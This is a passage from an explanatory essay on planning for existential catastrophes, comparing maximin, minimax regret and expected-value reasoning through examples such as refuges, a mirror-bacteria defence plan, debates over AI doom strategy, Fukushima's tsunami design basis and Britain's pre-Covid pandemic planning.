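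The planner could instead apply maximin only to survivable scenarios, which is the strong form of the principle written as a decision rule. Once she removes the extreme scenario, the worst result is 60% under plan A and 30% under plan B, so she picks A. That is a good choice with the first set of probabilities, but with the second it lowers humanity's chance of survival by 0.7 points. If the severe scenario had a probability of one in a million, she would still pick A and lower that chance by nearly two points.

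### Regret and the dying lake

In the planner's table, the hopeless scenario only produces a tie, but such a scenario can do more harm, as an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows. A lake seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding an iron compound might save it but would harm the land animals that drink there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals.

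| | Only iron can save the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst result of adding iron is −17, and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so a manager who follows maximin does nothing. The −17 comes from the case in which the lake dies whatever anyone does. Without that case, the worst results are −5 for adding iron and −12 for doing nothing, so the manager adds iron. Including the case in which the lake can't be saved therefore leads the manager not to add iron, even though iron could save the lake in other cases.

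Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, avoids this result without excluding any scenario. The regret of a choice is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome available in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Adding iron has a largest regret of 5, and doing nothing has a largest regret of 7, which arises when only iron could have saved the lake, so the manager adds iron. For the planner, plan A's largest regret is 2 points, in the mild scenario, and plan B's is 30, in the severe one, so she picks A. The extreme scenario doesn't affect her choice because both plans have zero regret in it.

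Minimax regret expresses the idea behind planning for survivable scenarios better than maximin does, because regret measures the difference a choice makes. But it still ignores probabilities, so the planner would choose A at 95%, 4% and 1% just as she did at 60%, 30% and 10%, and she would be wrong for the same reason as before. Savage later wrote *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which Harsanyi cites as a source for the rival expected-utility school.

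Hansson thought doing nothing was the properly cautious choice at the lake, because adding iron could lead to the worst outcome. He also noticed that even if the lake is certain to die, there are still animals to protect. A manager who plans only for cases where the lake can survive therefore overlooks harm to those animals. An existential catastrophe usually leaves less to protect. But a plan that made humanity's last decades miserable would do harm even in the scenarios where it failed, and a table that records only survival would omit that harm.

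### Precaution limited to catastrophe

Governments call this kind of reasoning the precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry". Under the mild version that countries adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the stronger versions lead "in no direction at all". Every course of action carries some risk, including regulation and inaction, so a strong principle forbids all of them.

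One remedy is to reserve the principle for catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did this in 2006 by borrowing conditions from Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner added that the threat has to be realistic. He asked readers to choose between two offers, one in which they would either get $100 or be shot, and another in which they would get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the odds would sensibly take the second.

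Unlike Gardiner's cautious chooser, who can be sure of nothing worse than a minor penalty, the planner has no acceptable minimum to secure, because neither plan A nor plan B guarantees humanity's survival. She also cares a great deal about gains above the minimum, because the two points that plan A gives up in the mild scenario are a 2% chance of extinction.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, doubts that the condition about gains often holds in public policy. If removing a possible catastrophe requires giving up almost nothing, everyone will agree to remove it, and the principle is trivial. Usually it requires giving up a lot. Removing the worst cases of climate change immediately would make energy much more expensive, and removing the worst cases of AI would mean losing great benefits to health and safety. He also notes that two standard examples of technologies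 to be cautious about, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

Even so, Sunstein defends maximin against the common criticism that only someone with an infinite fear of risk would follow it. Critics who say this describe choices with known probabilities, as Harsanyi did when he stipulated that the crash was very unlikely. The rule is meant for Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein's example is an urn with 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. He asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years.

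This reply is weaker than it seems, because a planner rarely needs an exact number. Sunstein himself thinks that pure uncertainty is rare and that officials can usually place a probability within some range. If the extreme scenario has a probability of 1%, plan A is better whenever the probability of the severe scenario is above about 6%. A planner who puts the severe scenario's probability between 10% and 40% should therefore choose A, and one who puts it between 1% and 5% should choose B. The choice is unclear only when the range includes 6%, as 2% to 20% does. For cases like that, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the others and what would be lost by avoiding it. Plan A loses at most two points and can gain thirty, so a planner with no view about where in the range the probability lies could reasonably choose it.

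Sunstein's other work suggests that people seldom have to depart from expected value. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general and lists four conditions that make it attractive. Under two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that even a tiny probability matters, so ordinary cost–benefit analysis already favors removing it. This fits Harsanyi's view that maximin gives good advice only where expected value gives nearly the same advice. The other two conditions are Knightian uncertainty and a distribution in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. Some of his reasons for precaution in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) are reasons to calculate expected value more carefully: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians put off precautions that cost money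 now and bring benefits much later.

### What the restriction repairs, and what it doesn't

Gardiner requires that threats be realistic, and Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the precautionary principle, observes that everyone working on the principle seems to agree that far-fetched fantasies don't warrant precaution. This requirement removes scenarios that are too improbable, whereas a test of survivability removes those that effort can't change. A planner who follows maximin needs both. Without the realism requirement, she may spend everything on a survivable invasion from another galaxy, and without the survivability test, a hopeless scenario can determine her choice, as it did at the lake.

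With both in place, the planner again considers the two quantities she would multiply to find expected value, the probability of a scenario and the difference that effort makes in it, but she reduces each to a yes or a no. A 4% scenario counts as much as a 40% one, provided both are realistic, so she chooses the wrong plan when the probabilities are 95%, 4% and 1%.

Her choice can also depend on where she draws the lines. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, concluded that remote scenarios are hard to separate from real possibilities in a principled way, and the boundary of survivability raises a similar problem. Suppose plan B offers a 5% chance of survival in the extreme scenario while plan A still offers none. Maximin then favors B if the planner counts 5% as a real chance, and A if she doesn't. A planner who used expected value, with scenario probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%,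 would switch to B only if it offered more than a 78% chance of survival in the extreme scenario.

Another difficulty is that the result can depend on how finely the planner divides the future. Hansson also found that precaution is sensitive to how people frame a decision, and the planner's table illustrates this. Its percentages are themselves probabilities. Plan B saves humanity in 99% of mild futures and plan A in 97%, so only B works in some mild futures. Likewise, only A works in some severe futures. All of these futures are survivable. If the planner lists them separately, each plan's worst result is certain extinction in a future where the other plan would have saved humanity. Restricted maximin then gives a tie, as the unrestricted rule did, and so does minimax regret. The expected values don't change, because dividing a scenario also divides its probability.

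## What counts as survivable, and what if the likely scenario is not?

Whether a scenario is survivable depends on preparation as well as on the event. The town in the flood example could survive five metres of water if it had firmer soil or a bigger budget. So a planner has to judge each scenario by what people could do about it as well as by how bad it is, and that judgment may change as they learn more.

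Refuges make a good first case because their purpose is clear. A refuge is a shelter that people stock and staff in advance, so that its occupants can outlive a global catastrophe and help rebuild. It prevents extinction only if the catastrophe kills everyone outside and spares those inside, because some people outside would survive a milder catastrophe anyway, and a worse one would kill the occupants too.

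### How large disasters get, and how evenly they kill

The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, built a model of when refuges would matter. It begins with the sizes of disasters. For many kinds, the chance that a given period brings one with a severity S above some level s roughly follows a power law:

P(S > s) = k × s^−α

The constant k reflects how common the disasters are, and the power α reflects how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, disasters at least ten times as severe are a tenth as common, so large and small ones do equal damage in the long run. If α is below 1, size grows faster than frequency falls, and most of the expected harm comes from the largest events. The first two columns below give powers that Hanson collected for deaths, and the other two follow from the formula.

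| Disaster | Power (α) | Frequency of events at least ten times as deadly | Expected deaths in each tenfold size band, compared with the band below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 1.35 | 4% | 0.4 times |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 26% | 2.6 times |
| Wars and earthquakes | 0.41 | 39% | 3.9 times |
| Measles and whooping cough | 0.26 | 55% | 5.5 times |

Hanson concluded that anyone willing to spend money on preventing or preparing for wars or plagues should spend the most on the largest ones, which would kill much of the world's population. He allowed an exception for big wars and plagues that grow out of small ones, as they often do, because preventing the small ones may then be the best protection. But preparations for small and large disasters can conflict. People in a tall building should stay put during a small fire until someone tells them to move, but that advice was deadly at the World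 Trade Center.

None of this yet separates a disaster that kills 99% of people from one that kills everyone, and for later generations that is the difference that counts. The data can't help, since they include no such event, so Hanson tried two assumptions. Under the first, the number of deaths simply equals the severity until it reaches the whole population. A disaster then either leaves many people alive or leaves nobody, and almost never comes close to the borderline. Under the second, people differ greatly in their ability to survive, because some live far away, have stores of food or are unusually healthy. If D is the number of deaths and T the total population,

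1/D = 1/S + 1/T

A disaster with a severity equal to the population now kills half of it, and one nine times as severe still spares a tenth.

With a curve that roughly fits deaths in war, the first assumption gives about a one in a thousand chance each year of a war that kills everyone. The second gives a one in 500,000 annual chance of a war that leaves fewer than a hundred people, the number Hanson assumed humanity needs to recover. (Groups of about seventy seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas.) The two estimates use the same record of wars but differ by a factor of 500 because of an assumption nobody has tested at that scale. Hanson called his analysis crude, and it is more useful for showing what the risk depends on than for estimating it.

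Refuges are worth building only under the second assumption. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, a disaster will hardly ever leave humanity just short of the number it needs, so the only useful work is to prevent large disasters altogether. If people vary a lot, a few more survivors can decide the outcome, and a refuge adds some exceptionally well-protected people without making the average person any safer. Hanson calculated that halving the number of survivors humanity needs would do as much good as making these wars about 25% less frequent. By the same arithmetic, cutting the number from a thousand to ten would be like making them about seven times rarer. (He wrote fifty times, which doesn't fit his other figures.)

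A hundred people in a refuge couldn't run a factory, and perhaps not even a farming village, so machines would break and most books would be useless. He therefore suggested housing real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers there, with their tools, and testing the idea by isolating people near a refuge to see whether they could return to a simple way of life. He estimated that the survivors' descendants would need up to twenty thousand years to regain today's population and productivity, a delay he considered a small loss compared with extinction.

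### How often a refuge would decide the outcome

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, reasoned that a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when nobody else could. He set aside the first condition and checked the other two against more than a dozen catastrophes from the literature.

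| Kind of catastrophe | Examples | What a refuge would add |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Runaway AI, alien invasion, self-replicating nanotechnology | Little or nothing, because the occupants die too |
| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Nothing, because enough people survive outside |
| Very long environmental damage | Climate change, supernovae | Little, because the damage outlasts the shelter |
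| Brief, intense destruction | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | Possibly the only survivors |
| Global food crisis | Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter | A food store that hungry outsiders can't reach |
| Social collapse | Extreme wars or pandemics | A group that is already organised |

Hanson lists earthquakes among the disasters whose worst cases matter most. Beckstead objects because rock breaks before it can store enough pressure for an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6, which is well short of what would cause human extinction. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and was nowhere near a global catastrophe. Every power law has to stop somewhere, so the same objection applies to any that someone extends beyond its data.

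The case for refuges is strongest where the occupants would be the sole survivors, but Beckstead found only two candidate scenarios, cobalt bombs and pandemics, and doubted both. A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon that would spread long-lasting radioactive dust. As far as the public record shows, nobody has built one, and the dust probably wouldn't spread evenly enough to kill everyone. To leave no other survivors, a pandemic would have to reach more than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples and the crews of submarines that can stay underwater for ninety days. Switzerland also has bunkers for its entire population. The world already contains many refuges that nobody designed as such, so a new one helps only if it provides something they lack.

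Other estimates of how many people humanity can lose also suggest that refuges would rarely determine whether it survives. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* judges extinction fairly unlikely even after a catastrophe that kills 99.99% of people, which would leave about 800,000 alive. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) guessed that civilisation would be significantly more likely than not to recover fully from a global catastrophe, though it called the chance of failure highly uncertain. If these judgements are right, humanity would probably survive without a refuge in nearly every catastrophe that spares at least one person in ten thousand. A refuge would then decide the outcome only in the narrow range of catastrophes that are deadlier than that but spare its occupants.

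Better refuges would make more scenarios survivable. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* considers shelters that could operate independently of the surface, making food chemically and shedding waste heat through groundwater or ice, and concludes that they show much promise. Most existing shelters hold no more than about a year of food, but the ground might stay deadly for decades after a cobalt bomb. A shelter that made its own food could make that scenario survivable. Beckstead's doubts still apply, because the scenario remains very unlikely. He conjectured, without arguing it in detail, that ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security would do more good than refuges, as would testing ways to expand food production quickly in a crisis.

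### Starting from mirror bacteria

A refuge would save very few people. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2025, instead looked for ways to keep most people alive through a biological catastrophe. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that August, he put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3%. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, describes that range as the risk of extinction in our lifetimes. The estimate is Snyder-Beattie's own judgement, and he gave no calculation for it.

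The most extreme case Snyder-Beattie considered was mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life uses the same form of DNA and the same form of protein. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite forms, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. They could infect people, many animals and perhaps plants, and persist in the soil. He thought the chance that a release would be catastrophic was probably above 10% but not necessarily above 80%.

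Modern medicine would be a poor first defence. Even if the United States turned all its antibiotic production to the purpose, he estimated, it could treat only about a tenth of its people, and they might have to take the drugs every day for life. Vaccines take months or years. So his team looked for cheap, simple things that would protect people while scientists worked on a cure. The resulting plan has "four pillars":

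- **Personal protection.** Reusable rubber-like masks, called elastomeric respirators, filter out about 99% of particles and keep for twenty years. His team hopes to bring the price down to about $10, at which one for every American would cost a little over $3 billion.
- **Protected buildings.** People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep. Fans can push filtered air into a building so that air leaks out through the cracks instead of in, and certain vapours and disinfectants can kill microbes indoors.
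- **Early detection.** Laboratories sequence genetic material from waste water to find diseases that spread before anyone falls ill.
- **Medical countermeasures.** Drugs or vaccines eventually let people return to normal life.

The evidence for the first two pillars is mixed. Laboratories keep mice without working immune systems alive with plastic, filters and careful handling, so the principle works in mice. But one of the vapours, which can cut airborne microbes 10,000-fold in a sealed room, would probably cut them only about thirtyfold in a real building, because air moves in and out. And the masks would be enough only if the air outside held few enough mirror bacteria. Nobody knows whether it would, though Snyder-Beattie thought there was a decent chance.

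Preparing for the extreme case covers some milder ones, but not all. Masks alone might be enough for a while against a disease that spreads from person to person. But a planner who thought only about mirror bacteria would leave out detection, the third pillar. Snyder-Beattie saw no need for it with mirror bacteria, because dying forests and animals would be impossible to miss. It could still be decisive against a slow disease that infects much of the world before showing symptoms.

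His team used the same approach to test whether people could survive the loss of agriculture. They asked a researcher to suppose that every crop died at the worst point in the harvest cycle and that nobody could ever grow crops again. They assumed this would be hopeless and planned to make the scenario easier until people could survive it, but they didn't need to, because the United States has about eighteen months of food in its supply chain, and bacteria that live on natural gas, which companies already grow as fish feed, could supply the rest. Snyder-Beattie said everyone in the United States could eat for 500 years using about 15% of the country's gas production and 6% of its electricity. He said the factories would cost $200 billion, but later corrected this to about $500 billion.

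That result reclassified a scenario as survivable before anyone had built anything. It is also only a calculation, and it applies to the country best placed to survive. Many European countries have closer to six months of food, and poorer countries may have neither the food stores nor the gas. Wiblin doubted that even the United States would convert its industry quickly enough.

Snyder-Beattie was frank that the four pillars have the same weakness. Much of the plan is untested, and he had not yet worn one of the respirators for a full working week. Human error could defeat the plan, as could a second disaster at the same time. An enemy might cause that second disaster deliberately, and he said the Soviet Union planned to follow nuclear strikes with biological weapons. Mirror bacteria might kill crops while people were struggling to protect themselves. The plan also assumes that somebody stops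 the attacker, but a hostile AI could keep releasing new diseases or add cyberattacks or drones. Snyder-Beattie was recruiting for the plan when he described it, so outsiders should wait for tests before they accept his view that biology ultimately favours the defender.

### When prevention is the only useful work

Open Philanthropy was still spending most of its biosecurity budget on prevention. Snyder-Beattie had once put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1% to 2%. By 2025 nearly all the scientists in the field, including most of those who had wanted to make the bacteria, agreed that nobody should, and he thought the risk might have fallen to 0.25%. Their agreement made a release less likely but did nothing to help anyone survive one.

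The formula for the value of effort leaves out prevention because it treats the scenarios' probabilities as fixed. Prevention shifts probability from one scenario to another, and shifting a given amount does the most good when it comes from the scenario where survival is least likely. In the three-scenario example, the chance of survival was 98% in the mild scenario, 50% in the severe one and 2% in the extreme one. Moving one percentage point of probability from the severe scenario to the mild one raises humanity's overall chance of survival by 0.48 percentage points. Moving it from the extreme scenario to the mild one doubles the gain to 0.96 points.

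A planner who decides a scenario is hopeless therefore has a reason to stop preparing for it, but not to ignore it, because it might still be preventable. Hanson reached the same conclusion about disasters that kill everyone. In the town, no wall can hold back a seven-metre flood, but a reservoir upstream might keep the river from rising that far.

### When the median scenario is fatal

The planner in the earlier example expected humanity to be fine but spent most of her effort preparing for a worse scenario. Some real planners do the same. Wiblin recalled an interview with Johannes Ackva, whose team advises donors on climate change. The team had decided to look for what would help if solar and wind power don't succeed, rather than focus on those technologies, because if they do succeed, the problem is largely solved already.

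A pessimist might agree with the first planner about how survivable each scenario is but think the extreme one is the most likely.

| Scenario | Baseline survival | Probability | Share of the value of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 98% | 10% | 2% |
| Severe | 50% | 30% | 85% |
| Extreme | 2% | 60% | 13% |

Her P(doom) is 74%, compared with 26% for the first planner. Both should put most of their effort into the severe scenario, because survival is most in doubt there. That scenario is worse than the first planner expects but better than the pessimist expects. "Prepare for a scenario worse than you expect" is therefore bad advice for the pessimist, because she can do least about scenarios worse than her median.

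Yudkowsky was even more pessimistic. On 1 April 2022 he published an essay announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group he founded to work on AI risk. The date suggested a joke, but he had been saying much the same on other days, according to Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). Yudkowsky argued that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. He acknowledged that people struggle to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival takes it "from 0% to 0%".

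Yudkowsky's remedy was to measure progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival, or log odds. If each doubling of the odds counts as one unit, raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million is worth one unit, the same as raising it from a third to a half. He called these gains dignity. If enough people added enough of them, humanity would survive, though he told readers not to rely on that.

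Ranking plans by log odds gives the same order as ranking them by the chance of survival, since the two always rise together. The only benefit of log odds is to make the plans easier for a person to compare. One reader of Ladish's essay explained that people may be better at sensing which of two plans is more dignified than at telling apart two chances that both look like zero. But a planner can go wrong by adding up log odds scenario by scenario. In the logistic model, a unit of progress adds equally to the log odds in every scenario, so she would end up favoring the most probable scenario again, however hopeless. She has to work out humanity's overall chance of survival first, then convert it to log odds.

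Suppose, for example, that a planner as gloomy as Yudkowsky sees the future like this.

| Scenario | Probability | Baseline survival | Share of the value of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as she expects | 90% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Better | 9% | 2% | 50% |
| Much better | 1% | 10% | 25% |

Humanity's overall chance of survival is 0.37%. One unit of progress in the logistic model raises it to 0.95%, and three quarters of the value of a small step comes from scenarios that she thinks have a combined probability of 10%. She could have found these scenarios more simply by asking which scenario humanity will probably have been in if it survives. When survival is unlikely in every scenario, the slope s(1 − s) is almost the same as s, so each scenario's share of the value of effort is close to its share of the futures in which humanity survives.

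### Playing to outs

Card players reason similarly. In Magic: The Gathering, a player who is far behind works out which cards could still win her the game, called her outs, and plays as if she will draw one, even when that is improbable, because she will usually lose if she only tries to limit the damage. Ladish suggested this as a replacement for "dying with dignity", which reminded him of terminally ill patients. He thought the strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and only the attitude differed. A leading alignment researcher had told him that hearing "all your plans will fail" was bad for motivation, though Ladish wasn't sure how common the effect was.

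The danger is self-deception. Yudkowsky wanted people to go on "mentally living in the world you think is reality", however sad that world is. He also warned them, as his character Coral warned Amber, against assuming whatever facts would make their plans work. If a plan needs three independent assumptions that are each 30% likely, as in the earlier example, the chance that all of them hold is only 2.7%.

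Ladish replied that "comfortable improbabilities" differ from things that have to go right if humanity is to survive at all. His point holds if survival really does require all three assumptions. Every plan then fails in the other 97.3% of futures, so a planner loses nothing by ignoring them. She can also sensibly work on just one of the three assumptions. Raising its probability from 30% to 60% doubles humanity's chance of survival, even though the other two will probably fail.

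But suppose the assumptions are merely convenient. A plan that has a 50% chance of working if all three hold, and no chance otherwise, succeeds 1.35% of the time. A plan that relies on none of them and works 2% of the time is better. A planner may find it hard to tell whether an assumption is necessary or convenient, because it starts to look necessary once she has built a plan around it. She can test it by trying to describe a way humanity could survive if it were false. If she can, the assumption is only convenient. The 2.7% figure also depends on the three being independent. If they share a cause, their joint probability could be as high as 30%, and planning around them would reduce the chance of success much less.

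Readers of Ladish's essay raised a more serious objection, which is that nobody can count the ways the future could go well as a card player counts her outs. A planner may be wrong about what would work, and she may think of only a small fraction of the ways to win. One way might be that things are less bad than she believes. In that case humanity would need ordinary competent work and trust among the people doing it, and a desperate gamble could destroy both. Suppose she sees one way to win, with a 1% chance, and the ways she hasn't noticed add up to 3%. A gamble that doubles the first chance and halves the second would seem to her to double the chance of winning, but it would lower the overall chance from 4% to 3.5%.

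One reader concluded that people should stop playing to outs and start learning about the state of the game. Ladish had partly anticipated this, saying that playing to outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them. He admitted that he knew of no outs and was working on things that one might require. He also dismissed most crazy or violent plans as stupid and unlikely to succeed. One critic, not fully satisfied, pointed out that doing great damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a slogan that inspires many good plans can still do harm if it leads a few people to think they need a dangerous one. Another imagined a hundred people each playing to a different out and getting in one another's way.

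The critics have the stronger argument when a plan would use up something others need, such as public trust or the goodwill of governments. Their objection that we don't know all the outs is weaker when a plan takes only its author's time, because a failed attempt leaves the unknown outs intact. For example, a researcher who spends two years on an alignment method that is unlikely to work closes off very little for anyone else.

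### Planning around an uncertain line

The town's engineers can test the soil to find out how high a wall it will bear, but for most existential risks, planners can only guess where the line between survivable and hopeless lies. A planner does better to give survivability a probability than to treat each scenario as whichever she thinks more likely, because that discards information. Suppose a programme would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points if a scenario is survivable and by nothing if it isn't. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the scenario is survivable, the programme raises the expected chance of survival in it by six points.

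She may also be able to pay for a study of whether the scenario is survivable. Suppose the scenario has a probability of 10%, so that the programme adds 0.6 percentage points to humanity's overall chance of survival, and that the same money spent elsewhere would add one point. On those figures she should spend it elsewhere. If she commissioned the study first, there is a 30% chance she would learn that the scenario is survivable, and the programme would then add two points. Otherwise she would spend the money elsewhere and add one point. Her average gain would rise from one point to 1.3, so the study is worth up to 0.3 points, nearly a third of what the whole budget could achieve without it.

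Few studies will be that conclusive. Still, the crop question took research rather than manufacturing to answer, and so would many of the doubts about the four pillars, such as whether people can wear the masks all day or how much filtered air an ordinary house can hold. Snyder-Beattie said that nobody in the world was working full time on improvised air filtration, and that at least one person should be. For questions like these, researchers should first find the boundary between survivable and unsurvivable scenarios, before anyone argues about which side of it to fund.

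AI offers fewer such tests, since nobody can rehearse a takeover by a superintelligence. A planner who can't tell where the line between survivable and unsurvivable scenarios lies can still favour work that is useful wherever it falls, most obviously work that buys time. The four pillars are meant to hold off a disease until medicine catches up, and Ladish's examples of looking for outs include policies that would delay dangerous AI and ease the race between its developers. More time helps whether a problem is nearly solved or not yet understood. But buying time can also require too great a sacrifice. One of Ladish's readers warned that bad plans for doing so are easy to think of, and that some of them look rational to anyone who has tacitly assumed there is no other way to win.

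## What happened when governments prepared for a chosen bad case?

Nobody can check a plan for surviving an extinction threat against results, but governments routinely choose bad scenarios to prepare for, and events have tested some of those choices. Official investigators later examined three in detail: the tsunami that engineers planned for at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the influenza pandemic that Britain expected before Covid-19, and the pandemic that American officials feared in 1976.

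### The design-basis wave at Fukushima

Nuclear engineers design a plant around a design-basis accident, the worst event it must withstand without a dangerous release of radiation. For natural hazards, they choose the strength of an earthquake or the height of a wave and design the safety systems to survive it. They have to prove much less about how the plant would handle anything worse, which they call "beyond design basis".

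A design basis gives builders a single target, as the strong form of the principle does, but the target usually depends on how rare an event is and needn't be the worst event the plant could be made to survive. According to the American Nuclear Society, engineers in the United States design plants against the most severe natural events known or estimated to have happened in the last 10,000 years. The society concluded that flooding there should not exceed the design basis by as much as it did at Fukushima. This is less reassuring for many plants than for one. If conditions stay the same, the chance that next year brings an event worse than any in the last 10,000 years is about 1 in 10,000. If a hundred plants run for forty years each and face independent hazards, the chance that at least one of them meets such an event is 33%.

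The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was meant to withstand a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres. Greenpeace, which campaigns against nuclear power, reported in *Lessons from Fukushima* that the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had neglected older historical records when it assessed earthquake hazards, although international practice was to use them. In 2008 an internal study warned of a wave of more than 10 metres. Company officials called this "unrealistic", and TEPCO gave the regulator the figure only four days before the disaster. On 11 March 2011 the tsunami flooded the site to a height of about 14 or 15 metres. It knocked out the backup power for the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The foreword to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's main report on the disaster, calls it the worst accident at a nuclear power plant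 since Chernobyl.

The IAEA had sent a team to Japan within weeks. According to a summary of the mission's conclusions, the plant's designers had considered tsunamis, but the plant had too little defence in depth against them. Defence in depth means several independent layers of protection, so that a disaster requires all of them to fail. A sea wall is one layer. A backup generator on a hill is another, and it works whether the wave is ten or fifteen metres high.

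The later report was harsher. The agency found, in passages that the International Business Times quoted, that TEPCO took no interim measures after its tsunami estimates rose, and that the regulator didn't require it to act promptly. The agency partly blamed an assumption, built up over decades in Japan, that the plants' design was robust enough to protect them. According to Business Standard's *Japan under-estimated Fukushima tsunami risk*, the agency also found weaknesses that nobody had fully examined with a probabilistic safety assessment, which calculates how likely each chain of failures is.

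A rough calculation of that kind shows why "unrealistic" was a poor reason to do nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the plant had 20 years left to run and TEPCO's managers gave the 2008 study a 10% chance of being right. If the study was right, such a wave would come about once every 500 years. The chance of the wave in those 20 years is then about 0.4%. If the accident would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is around $390 million, so any measure that would prevent the accident for less than that is worth the money. A much higher sea wall might fail this test, but watertight doors and a spare generator on high ground would probably pass it.

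### Britain's influenza plan

The British government plans for emergencies with a "reasonable worst case". For each risk, officials describe a single challenging but plausible scenario and use it to decide what hospitals, councils and emergency services should be ready for. The scenarios appear in a classified assessment and, in less detail, in the public National Risk Register. According to the instructions, they are not predictions.

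Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, explains in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that before 2020 officials excluded any scenario whose likelihood fell below a threshold. In 2014 and 2016, the threshold was a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. Two scenarios for infectious disease in people met that threshold.

| Year of assessment | Deaths, pandemic influenza | Deaths, other emerging disease |
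|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 went on to kill more than 200,000 people in the UK, about a quarter of the 2019 figure for influenza and a thousand times the figure for other diseases. The comparison is loose because the influenza scenario assumed no countermeasures, whereas Britain had lockdowns and eventually vaccines. Britain's planning case was severe enough, unlike TEPCO's, but Hallett still concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

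The low figure came from SARS, a coronavirus that spread in 2002 and 2003 without becoming a pandemic. An expert committee had called an outbreak on that scale likely but warned that it could not make estimates for anything larger. The health department still based its scenario for diseases other than influenza entirely on SARS, and so told everyone who relied on the assessment that such a disease would stay small. The 2019 version assumed that basic contact tracing would contain it. Britain therefore planned contact tracing for an outbreak that would kill 200 people but nothing comparable for one that would kill 820,000, and Covid-19 fell between the two.

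Officials believed the influenza plan would also work for other threats, and had a saying, "ready for flu, ready for anything". Hallett thought this might have been true in principle, but the government virtually abandoned the plan when Covid-19 arrived. She also looked for the national plan for SARS that successive risk assessments had mentioned. Nobody produced it, and she wasn't satisfied that it had ever existed.

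### Planning for deaths

Hallett's other main criticism was of the national strategy's aim, and it would have applied even if the pandemic had been influenza. The strategy, which dated from 2011, assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die, which makes 837,500 deaths in a country of 67 million. It aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as fifteen weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three. When ministers heard that Britain was well prepared, it meant that the country was prepared to cope with deaths on that scale.

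The strategy considered it almost certain that nobody could contain a new virus, either abroad or when it reached Britain. It advised people to wash their hands and to stay at home if they were ill, but encouraged those who were well to carry on as normally as possible. It never mentioned suppression, which means trying to reduce infections enough to make the epidemic shrink.

Part of the cause was technical. The scenario was deliberately "unmitigated", meaning that it left out any government response, because the effect of countermeasures would depend on the virus. This is a sensible starting point because it gives planners something like a figure for baseline survival. But they then have to estimate how much each possible effort would improve on that figure, and the British planners largely skipped this step and prepared to manage the baseline. They could not have used the formula for the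 value of effort, because they had estimated the scenario's probability but not the leverage.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 struck, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" did far more damage than planning for influenza rather than a coronavirus. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine that predated him, although he had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, agreed that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but said they also needed a practical plan in case everything else failed.

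Whitty's qualification is fair, because an attempt at suppression may fail and the country would then need working mortuaries. But Britain had given no prior thought to suppression. In March 2020 the government ordered people to stay at home without ever having assessed the side effects. National output fell by 25% between February and April, partly because of the lockdown. Planners who had studied lockdowns beforehand might have found ways to avoid one, or decided in advance never to impose one.

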